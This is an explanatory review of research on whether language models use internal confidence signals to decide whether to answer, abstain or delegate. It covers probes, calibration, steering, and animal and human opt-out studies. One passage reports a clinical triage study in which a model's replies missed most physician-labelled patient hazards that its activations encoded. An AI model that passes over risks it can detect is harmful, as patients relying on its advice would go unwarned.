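# Do language models use their internal confidence signals to regulate their behaviour?

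## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones, but the models may carry information about which answers are right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review studies in which models could distinguish questions they would answer correctly from questions they would get wrong, and others in which models showed little such ability.

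A model can have that information without acting on it. If it doubts an answer, it could decline to give it, which researchers call abstention. It could also check its work, call a tool such as a search engine, or ask the user for help. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), models scored their own grasp of each question and were more accurate on the questions they scored higher, but they did not consistently spend more or less reasoning on those questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining, and concluded that confidence does drive it. Both findings can be true, since a signal may affect one behaviour and not another. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) conclude that information which predicts a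 model's success often does not change what the model does.

### Monitoring and control

The terms for this distinction come from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided memory processes into two levels. At the object level, a person learns, stores and retrieves information. The meta level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level that updates this model. Control is the flow from the meta level that starts, continues or stops an action at the object level.

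Their recurring example is a student preparing for an exam. The student judges how well they have learned a word pair (monitoring), then studies it longer or moves on (control). During the exam, the student can have a quick feeling of knowing an answer before recalling it, and that feeling affects whether they search their memory at all.

Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as logically independent of control because controlling a system, like speaking into a handset, gives no information about the other end. They also described a "spylike mechanism", which has information about a system but no power over it. The equivalent in a language model is a knowing-doing gap, where an observer can read a property from the model's internal activity but the model's action does not follow it.

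It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone which half has failed. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, people were told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall, and they then recalled 49% of the items. The score doesn't show whether they misjudged how much they had learned or stopped studying while still in doubt.

The same ambiguity affects tests on language models. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, put questions to 20 models and, after each answer, asked the model to keep or withdraw it. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Eight withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by at least 15 percentage points. Each model took the test only once, so these groupings are rough. Cacioli reads the first group's behaviour as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with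 no monitoring at all, since a model that could not detect its errors would also keep everything. Showing a knowing-doing gap therefore requires measuring the confidence signal independently of the behaviour in question.

Most language models have no separate component that corresponds to a meta level, so this report uses the borrowed terms "monitoring" and "control" to describe functions that a single network could carry out together. Monitoring means estimating how good one's own knowledge or reasoning is, and control means using that estimate to choose what to do.

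### How a model produces an answer, and four measures of confidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through the stack as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The numbers at a given point are the model's activations there. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

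$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

The most direct measure, log-probability confidence, is the probability that this distribution gives to the chosen answer. It is easy to obtain for multiple-choice questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had models reply with a single digit from 1 to 4 and read off the probabilities of the four digits. Open questions are harder because the probability of one answer can be split among many wordings. Steyvers and Peters describe a common workaround, which is to let the model answer, ask it in a separate prompt whether the answer is true, and measure the probability of "true" relative to "false".

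Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Researchers can measure confidence by agreement across samples, without using probabilities or a self-report. They ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the same answer comes back. If eight out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.8. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel with a theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

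The fourth measure is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations rather than its output. To build a linear probe for correctness, a researcher records the activation vector $h$ for many questions, labels each of the model's answers right or wrong, and finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ tends to be high when the answer is right. If the same weights work on new questions, the activations contain an internal confidence signal, meaning information about whether the answer is likely to be correct. However, the researcher found the direction $w$ using labels that the model did not have, so the model's later layers may never use it.

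The measures can disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing, and Steyvers and Peters report that token-based measures usually separate right from wrong answers better. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), a study of ten models on factual multiple-choice questions, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy until the researchers trained the models to improve it. By contrast, self-reported scores were useful in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. A claim about "the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the task.

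### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.3, and 15 are right. It gets 60 right in all.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To put a number on departures from this, researchers sort the $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

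$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The model in the example has an ECE of zero. If it had reported 0.99 and 0.8 for the same two groups, the gaps would have been 0.09 and 0.5, and the ECE would have been about 0.30.

Discrimination is a different property, the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In the example, 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and they tie in 750, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

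Either property can occur without the other. Reporting 0.99 and 0.8 makes the model poorly calibrated but leaves its AUROC at 0.81, because the order of the questions by confidence has not changed. A model that gave 0.6 to all 100 questions would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to decline. Real models often fall in between. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whose AUROC was 0.778 and whose confidence was well above its accuracy.

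Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, $T$, before the softmax. If two options have logits 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 without scaling and 0.73 with $T = 4$. Researchers choose $T$ on a separate set of questions so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. The option with the highest logit still has the highest probability, so the answers and their accuracy do not change. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

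The raw probabilities from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were far too extreme, so Kumaran, Daw and colleagues needed a temperature of 4.1. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC 0.90. They treat AUROC as unaffected by the scaling, which is exactly true for two options. With four, scaling can change how some questions rank by confidence, because the top probability depends on all four logits.

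### The same signal with and without control

Suppose the model in the example abstains on half of its questions. If it declines the 50 with confidence 0.3, it answers the other 50 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 90%. If it declines 50 at random, it answers about 25 from each group and gets about 30 right, an accuracy of about 60%, the same as when it answers every question.

Monitoring is identical in the two cases, with the same confidence values, ECE and AUROC. The abstention rate is also the same, and only control differs. An abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of control, and a prompt that urges caution could raise it without making the model any more selective.

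Cacioli captures this difference by subtracting the withdrawal rate on right answers from the rate on wrong ones. The model that declines the half of the questions it is least confident about withholds 35 of its 40 wrong answers and 15 of its 60 right ones, or 87.5% against 25%, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. For the random policy, the expected difference is zero. The measure reflects both monitoring and control, so a model that faithfully followed a worthless signal would also score zero.

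Kumaran, Daw and colleagues describe abstention as a process with two separate stages. First the model forms a confidence $C$. Then a policy compares $C$ with a threshold, and the model answers if $C$ is above it. In the example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 gives the 90% result. In practice the switch from abstaining to answering is gradual, so the researchers fit a curve for the probability of abstaining at each level of confidence. They define the threshold as the level at which the model abstains half the time.

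A good fit still does not establish that confidence causes the choice. For that, researchers need to change the signal and watch what happens, and the main tool is activation steering: adding a chosen direction to a model's activations during a run. They average the activations over cases of high confidence, subtract the average over cases of low confidence, and add a multiple of the difference, $v$, to the residual stream at some layer:

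$$r' = r + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should push the model towards high confidence and a negative one towards low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues built their direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights, and scaled it to 3% of the stream's magnitude at each layer. If abstention changes with $\alpha$, something along that direction influences whether the model abstains. Showing that it is confidence takes further argument, because $v$ contains every systematic difference between the two sets of trials.

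### First-order and second-order confidence

A confidence signal can have two origins, which Fleming and Daw (2017) describe for human decisions in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. First-order confidence comes directly from the evidence that produced the choice. Second-order confidence is a separate evaluation of the choice, based on evidence that is related but not identical to the original evidence.

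Their basic case is a person who judges whether something on a screen is moving left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$). The person receives a noisy sample $X$, normally distributed around $d$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if $X$ is above zero. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the first-order confidence in the chosen answer as

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

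This confidence can never fall below 0.5, because the person picks the side that the evidence favours and then judges that choice on the same evidence. With $\sigma = 1$ and a sample of 0.05, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.52.

If another sample arrives after the choice, this time at −1, the two samples together give a probability of about 0.13 that the answer was correct, and the person can recognise a mistake. Fleming and Daw treat such late evidence as a special case of their second-order model. In the general model, the choice and the confidence judgement rest on two samples with a correlation $\rho$ between them. The confidence judgement also uses the person's own choice, which gives information about the sample that led to it. When the correlation is perfect and both samples are equally noisy, the evaluation adds no information, and the model reduces to the first-order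 one.

Liu and colleagues explain that psychologists use a statistic called meta-d′ to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is in the same units as d′, which measures the person's ability at the task itself. If the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1, confidence captures all the information behind the choices, and a lower ratio means that some of it has been lost. A ratio above 1 suggests that confidence also draws on other information, which a second-order evaluation would allow.

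*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence only restates the token probabilities that produced the answer, while on a second-order account it reflects a further assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Steyvers and Peters suspect that models may not make this further assessment unless a prompt asks for it or the architecture provides it, but Kumaran and colleagues report evidence that models make one before they are asked for a rating.

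A low number is not by itself a sign of second-order confidence. With four options, first-order confidence in the chosen answer cannot fall below 0.25, so the 0.3 in the 100-question example could come straight from the output probabilities. Control doesn't require a second-order signal either, since a threshold on token probabilities would be enough to decline the half of those questions with low confidence. The difference matters more after the model has answered. A model with only first-order confidence could flag that the choice was close, but it could not judge that another answer was better than the one it had just chosen.

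### Four claims of rising strength

"The model uses its confidence" can mean several things, and the studies of it support claims of very different strength.

1. An observer can decode the signal. A probe or some other measure separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions. This is compatible with Nelson and Narens's spy, which has the information and no influence.

2. The signal predicts the choice. The model tends to abstain, check or ask for help where its confidence is low. A common cause could produce the same pattern. An obscure topic might lower confidence and, quite separately, trigger a habit of caution that the model picked up in training. Researchers can pit confidence against rivals such as the difficulty of the question, but only against the rivals they think to measure.

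3. Changing the signal changes the choice. Steering or a similar intervention raises confidence and abstention falls, or lowers confidence and abstention rises. This answers the worry about a common cause, provided that the intervention acts on confidence and does not simply make the model readier to answer.

4. The choice also responds properly to stakes and instructions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering pays when confidence, if well calibrated, is above $L/(1+L)$. In the 100-question example, a penalty of 0.25 puts the threshold at 0.2, and the model should answer everything. A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, and the model should answer only the confident half. At a penalty of 20 the threshold is 0.95 and it should answer nothing. A model that declined the same 50 questions at every penalty could satisfy the first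 three claims and would still fail this one.

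## What can be read from a model's internal states

Most research on internal confidence signals addresses the weakest of these four claims, that an observer can decode the signal. For factual questions, probes usually separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.9. It is less clear what the probes have learned to detect and whether the model uses that information.

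### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their first measure, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it judges its own answer in a separate prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With examples, calibration improved, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were substantially more accurate than answers overall.

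Their second measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question before it proposes any answer. The researchers had each model answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 30 times per question. They then added a small output component and trained it, together with the rest of the model, to predict the share of right answers. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. With no further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. P(IK) also responded to context. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article. These results show that a model can learn to predict its own success. They are weaker evidence that the original activations already contained the prediction, because the training changed the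 whole model.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to predict whether a sentence is true from a language model's activations, without changing the model itself. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, both Meta models, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when trained on representations of the sentences from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

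They also shuffled the true and false labels and trained the classifier again, to see whether it could memorise its examples. It fitted 86% of the training sentences with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones, so memorisation cannot explain the whole result. However, this test can't show whether the classifier relied on the sentences' truth or on their wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both.

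Most of these sentences came from the researchers' tables, and judging someone else's statement differs from judging one's own answer. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B generated, the classifier's accuracy was 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. It reached 71% at the best layer after the researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold using some of those sentences.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed answers that four Mistral and Llama 3 models had written freely, and found that the results depended heavily on which token they probed. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply, and 0.85 at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The best measure they tested based on output scores reached 0.75.

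They then used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories. The gains were largest where the model's samples showed no preference for the right answer. The activations therefore held information about which answer was right that the model's usual choice did not reflect. However, the probe had an advantage because it had learned from labelled answers to similar questions.

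### One probe, step by step

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations predict success before the model starts its answer. The study used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

To make the labels, the researchers first had each model answer every question once, always choosing the most likely token, and then marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses were rare. A reply of "I don't know" counted as wrong.

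Next they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question, when the model has processed the whole question but produced nothing. They averaged these vectors over the questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and over those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference between the averages gives the probe's direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. With $\mu$ as the midpoint of the two averages, the score for a new question is

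$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive score means that the activation vector lies on the side of the questions the model got right.

To choose the layer, the researchers set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions and compared every second layer, or every fourth in the larger models. The signal was weak in early layers and levelled off around the middle layers. They did not reuse these questions, because a layer that scored highest partly by luck would have looked better on them than it was.

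They split the remaining TriviaQA questions into five parts, computed the direction from four and measured the AUROC on the fifth, repeating this so that each part was the test set once. Then they applied the same direction, without retraining, to other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%, and they trained a text-only classifier to predict whether the tested model would answer correctly, using a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

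| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

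On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A classifier can therefore reach a high AUROC on familiar questions without access to the model's internals. On new subjects (birth years and cities), however, the probe beat the text-only classifier for every model. Stated confidence was mostly a poor guide, although for Llama 3.3 70B it did better than the probe on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84).

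Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions tended to have the lowest scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also captures confidence. This supports the second claim, that the signal predicts the choice, but the evidence is weaker because "I don't know" was labelled as wrong, so the probe may have learned in part to recognise questions that the model would decline.

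### How far the signal transfers

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) shows the same pattern in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers trained a detector on 30,000 questions that require several facts, which the model answered from memory. The detector combines activations from one layer with token probabilities, attention patterns and measures of what each layer adds to the residual stream. Its AUROC was 0.84 on new questions of the same kind. On three datasets of simpler questions not used in training, it scored 0.92 (PopQA), 0.81 (Natural Questions) and 0.87 (TriviaQA). A detector that used only the activations did almost as well.

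Liu, Tang and Tung gave their text-only classifiers both the question and the answer. The best of these scored 0.83 on familiar questions, nearly matching the detector, but was clearly worse than the detector on the three new datasets, where it scored 0.85, 0.77 and 0.77. Methods that measure agreement across sampled answers compared better with the detector. On TriviaQA, one that drew ten extra answers per question scored 0.92 and beat the detector. On the other two new datasets, the detector had no significant lead over the best such method. Its main advantage there is that it takes less compute, since it needs only the answer the model has already given.

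Probes that predict whether an answer is correct transfer only partly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than a simple measure based on the model's output scores. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that draw on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Together with the failures on GSM8K, this suggests that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of task, rather than one general signal.

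### Difficulty, topic and self-knowledge

A probe can predict a model's errors well by recognising hard questions, without detecting what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes such shortcuts. If a model makes more errors in history than in physics, a probe can succeed by identifying the subject. Such a probe would predict an error on a question about Abraham Lincoln even if the model knew the answer. The study proposes a way to measure the combined effect of these shortcuts without requiring researchers to identify each one.

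As another control, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design but with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.41 and 0.48. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models' averages should have been higher on the same set. Instead, each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, so part of the signal is specific to the model, but the differences are small.

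Researchers can also compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty and topic constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made comparisons both across questions and within a question, early in a model's reasoning. Activations added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones within a question. Orgad and colleagues' gains from choosing among 30 answers are also within-question evidence.

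Even a signal specific to the model may track something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. A probe that relied on this could miss a common misconception, which a model may recall as readily as a fact. Liu, Tang and Tung found a similar problem when they supplied a passage with each question. The attention part of their detector responded to whether the answer appeared word for word in the passage. When a wrong answer appeared there and the attention signal changed the detector's verdict, the change was nearly always for the worse.

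### Why decoding does not show use

Suppose a probe passes all these controls and its direction $w$ really does track the model's confidence. A later layer reads the residual stream $r$ through its own weights, which a matrix $W$ can represent. If confidence changes and moves the stream by $\alpha w$, the layer receives

$$W(r + \alpha w) = Wr + \alpha Ww$$

The probe's score changes by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. But if $Ww = 0$, the layer receives the same input as before (leaving aside the rescaling that models apply between layers). If this holds for every later layer and for the output, the signal is easy to decode but has no effect on the model's output. Such information could be a by-product of other computation. For instance, activations that represent how common a name is would also help predict whether the model can answer questions about that person.

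A model may have a signal that a probe fails to find. Suppose two activations each take the value 1 or −1 equally often, and the answer is right exactly when they match. Every linear probe on this pair has an AUROC of 0.5, yet a later layer could compute the match and act on it. In practice, linear probes seem to miss little on factual questions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear and non-linear probes had nearly the same AUROC as each other at each layer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

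A probe can also fail because it learned from the wrong examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction from TriviaQA was close to useless on GSM8K, but a direction computed from GSM8K questions did reasonably well on new GSM8K questions. The probe's design matters too. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found that two probes on the same activations from mathematical reasoning ranked two kinds of failure in opposite orders.

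### The clinical triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between what a probe can decode and what a model does. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was given 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which physicians had labelled as hazards that needed action. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

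This probe measures knowledge of hazards, not confidence, because its labels record whether the patient was at risk rather than whether the model's reply was right. The result therefore does not show that the model doubted its reassuring replies and gave them anyway.

The gap is also smaller than the 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report. They subtracted the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC, which is on a different scale. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the model 70%. The researchers also scored replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice that staff should contact the patient's provider. With a refined search, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9%.

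Part of the probe's score may come from how the researchers assembled the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done most of its processing, which suggests that much of the score comes from wording, though it is hard to know how much without a text-only baseline.

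The researchers then tried to get the models to catch the hazards they had missed by changing their activations. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of labelled medical concepts that users can turn up or down. In Qwen, they adjusted hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler components. They also steered Qwen along the average difference between its activations for hazards it had caught and for those it had missed.

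| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features adjusted | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
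| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering helped on balance, and it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers did not test a random direction at strength 10, but at strength 5 a random direction did more harm than good, while the chosen direction produced a net gain of ten cases. Something along the chosen direction therefore probably influences the reply.

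The failures are harder to interpret. Adjusting the hazard features changed nothing, but neither did adjusting random features, so the intervention may have been too weak to test whether the hazard features matter. The steering direction was only partly aligned with the one that separates hazards from harmless cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction), so the experiment did not directly test whether the model uses the information that the probe decoded. The comparison also covers only hazards, so it does not show whether strong steering made the model better at recognising danger or just more likely to raise an alarm in any case.

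## Opt-out tests on animals, people and language models

In an opt-out test, the subject can decline questions, and researchers check whether it declines the ones it would have got wrong. These tests measure behaviour, whereas probes show only what a model's activations contain, not what the model does with that information. Opt-out tests suit animals because they require neither speech nor access to the subject's internals, and researchers have since adapted them for language models.

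### Monkeys that decline memory tests

Robert Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) describes a 2001 experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out after a delay. On some trials, a monkey could take or decline the test after the delay, before the choices appeared. On others, it had to take the test. A right answer earned a favourite food, and declining earned a less tasty but guaranteed one. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, so they tended to decline when their memory was poor.

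A long-standing objection to such experiments is that an animal could learn which tests are hard without monitoring itself. In an early study, a dolphin had to distinguish a tone of 2,100 Hz from lower tones, and could press a third paddle to get an easy tone instead. It pressed that paddle mainly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, which were the ones it confused. Because its answers to those tones had often gone unrewarded, it may have learned to avoid those particular sounds without monitoring itself.

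Hampton describes two more ways an animal could pass an opt-out test without introspection. First, animals hesitate over hard choices, and they could learn to decline whenever they hesitate. Second, they could pass through response competition. If the option to decline appears alongside the answers, an animal with no strong inclination towards any answer may choose it by default.

Transfer tests address the objection about learned avoidance. An animal that has learned to avoid particular stimuli should have to learn again when the stimuli change, but Hampton's monkeys saw new pictures every day and still declined tests selectively. On some trials Hampton showed no picture before the delay, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined because there was nothing to remember. They also declined more often after long delays. Since they decided before the choices appeared, neither hesitation over the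 choices nor response competition explains the result. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys assessed their own memory, though a monkey might instead have recognised that it was attentive, perhaps from its posture.

In other experiments, the decision comes after the answer. In a betting task described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, monkeys picked out a picture they had seen and then chose one of two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers. This design rules out response competition as an explanation, but not hesitation, because the monkey has already experienced how long it took to answer when it chooses an icon.

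*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) extended the opt-out test to a more complex kind of memory. Monkeys saw five pictures in a row and had to say which of two had come first. They were less accurate when the two had appeared close together, and they avoided those tests more often. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Researchers still disagree about whether an animal that acts on its uncertainty also knows that it is uncertain, but a signal can control an animal's choice whether or not the animal is aware of it.

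### People who withhold answers

People can state their confidence, so researchers can measure monitoring and control separately. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and rated the chance that each answer was right. They then retook the test for money and could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other.

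The researchers used a gamma correlation to measure how closely students' confidence in an answer matched whether it was right and whether they volunteered it. Gamma compares pairs of questions that differ on both of the measures being correlated. It is 1 if the two measures always rank a pair the same way and 0 if they do so half the time. When students wrote their own answers, confidence had a correlation of 0.87 with being right and 0.97 with volunteering the answer. On a multiple-choice version, the figures were 0.68 and 0.93. The students therefore followed their confidence more closely than its accuracy justified.

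A simple rule, with one confidence threshold for each student, accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or leave blank. The threshold averaged 0.61 under the small penalty and 0.84 under the large one, compared with ideal values of 0.50 and 0.91. With written answers and the small penalty, selective answering raised the accuracy of the answers given from about 47% to 76% but reduced the number of right answers by about a fifth.

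A second experiment, with 30 students, added questions that tend to produce confident mistakes, such as the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. On these questions, confidence correlated only 0.26 with being right, compared with 0.90 on ordinary questions, but it still correlated 0.88 with volunteering an answer. Monitoring had largely failed, while control was mostly intact. An observer who saw only the students' choices could tell that they selected their answers badly, but not which of the two had failed.

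These correlations do not show whether confidence causes the choice. Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice*, tested this by separating people's learning from their judgements of it. People studied some items three times in the first round and once in the second, and other items in the reverse order. By the end they remembered both sets equally well, but they judged one set to be less well learned and chose to restudy it. When people made their judgements after a delay, both the difference in judgements and the preference disappeared. Study choices therefore followed people's judgements of their learning rather than their actual memory.

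### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tests to 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Ackerman avoided self-reports because models learn from human writing about thoughts and feelings, and can produce convincing introspective talk without introspecting.

Each model first took a baseline test, which recorded its answer to every question. In the Delegate Game, the model then saw 50 earlier questions with its own answers, but not whether those answers were correct. It also saw whether a teammate had answered each question correctly. For each new question, it could answer or delegate to the teammate, and its goal was to maximise the team's score.

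The best policy is a threshold rule. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its confidence is below 0.6. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model would answer the 50 on which its confidence is 0.9 and get 45 right. The teammate would get about 30 of the others right, for a total of about 75. Either alone would get about 60.

Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 500 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman also included a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the effect of subject from that of format.

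Like the dolphin, a model might delegate because a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for visible signs of difficulty: subject, type of answer, human difficulty ratings, length and the share of non-letter characters. For models that return token probabilities, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The first result is the correlation between being right at baseline and choosing to answer in the game, after removing what the controls can predict (a partial correlation). Many models had positive, statistically significant correlations, but few had them on all four question sets. The highest was 0.3, or about 9% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained.

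This measure penalises a model for poor monitoring as well as poor control. At baseline, the AUROC of the models' token probabilities was only between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that followed its confidence perfectly would still often delegate the wrong questions. Ackerman's second measure replaces correctness with the entropy of the baseline answer, which shows how widely the model spread its probability over the options:

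$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

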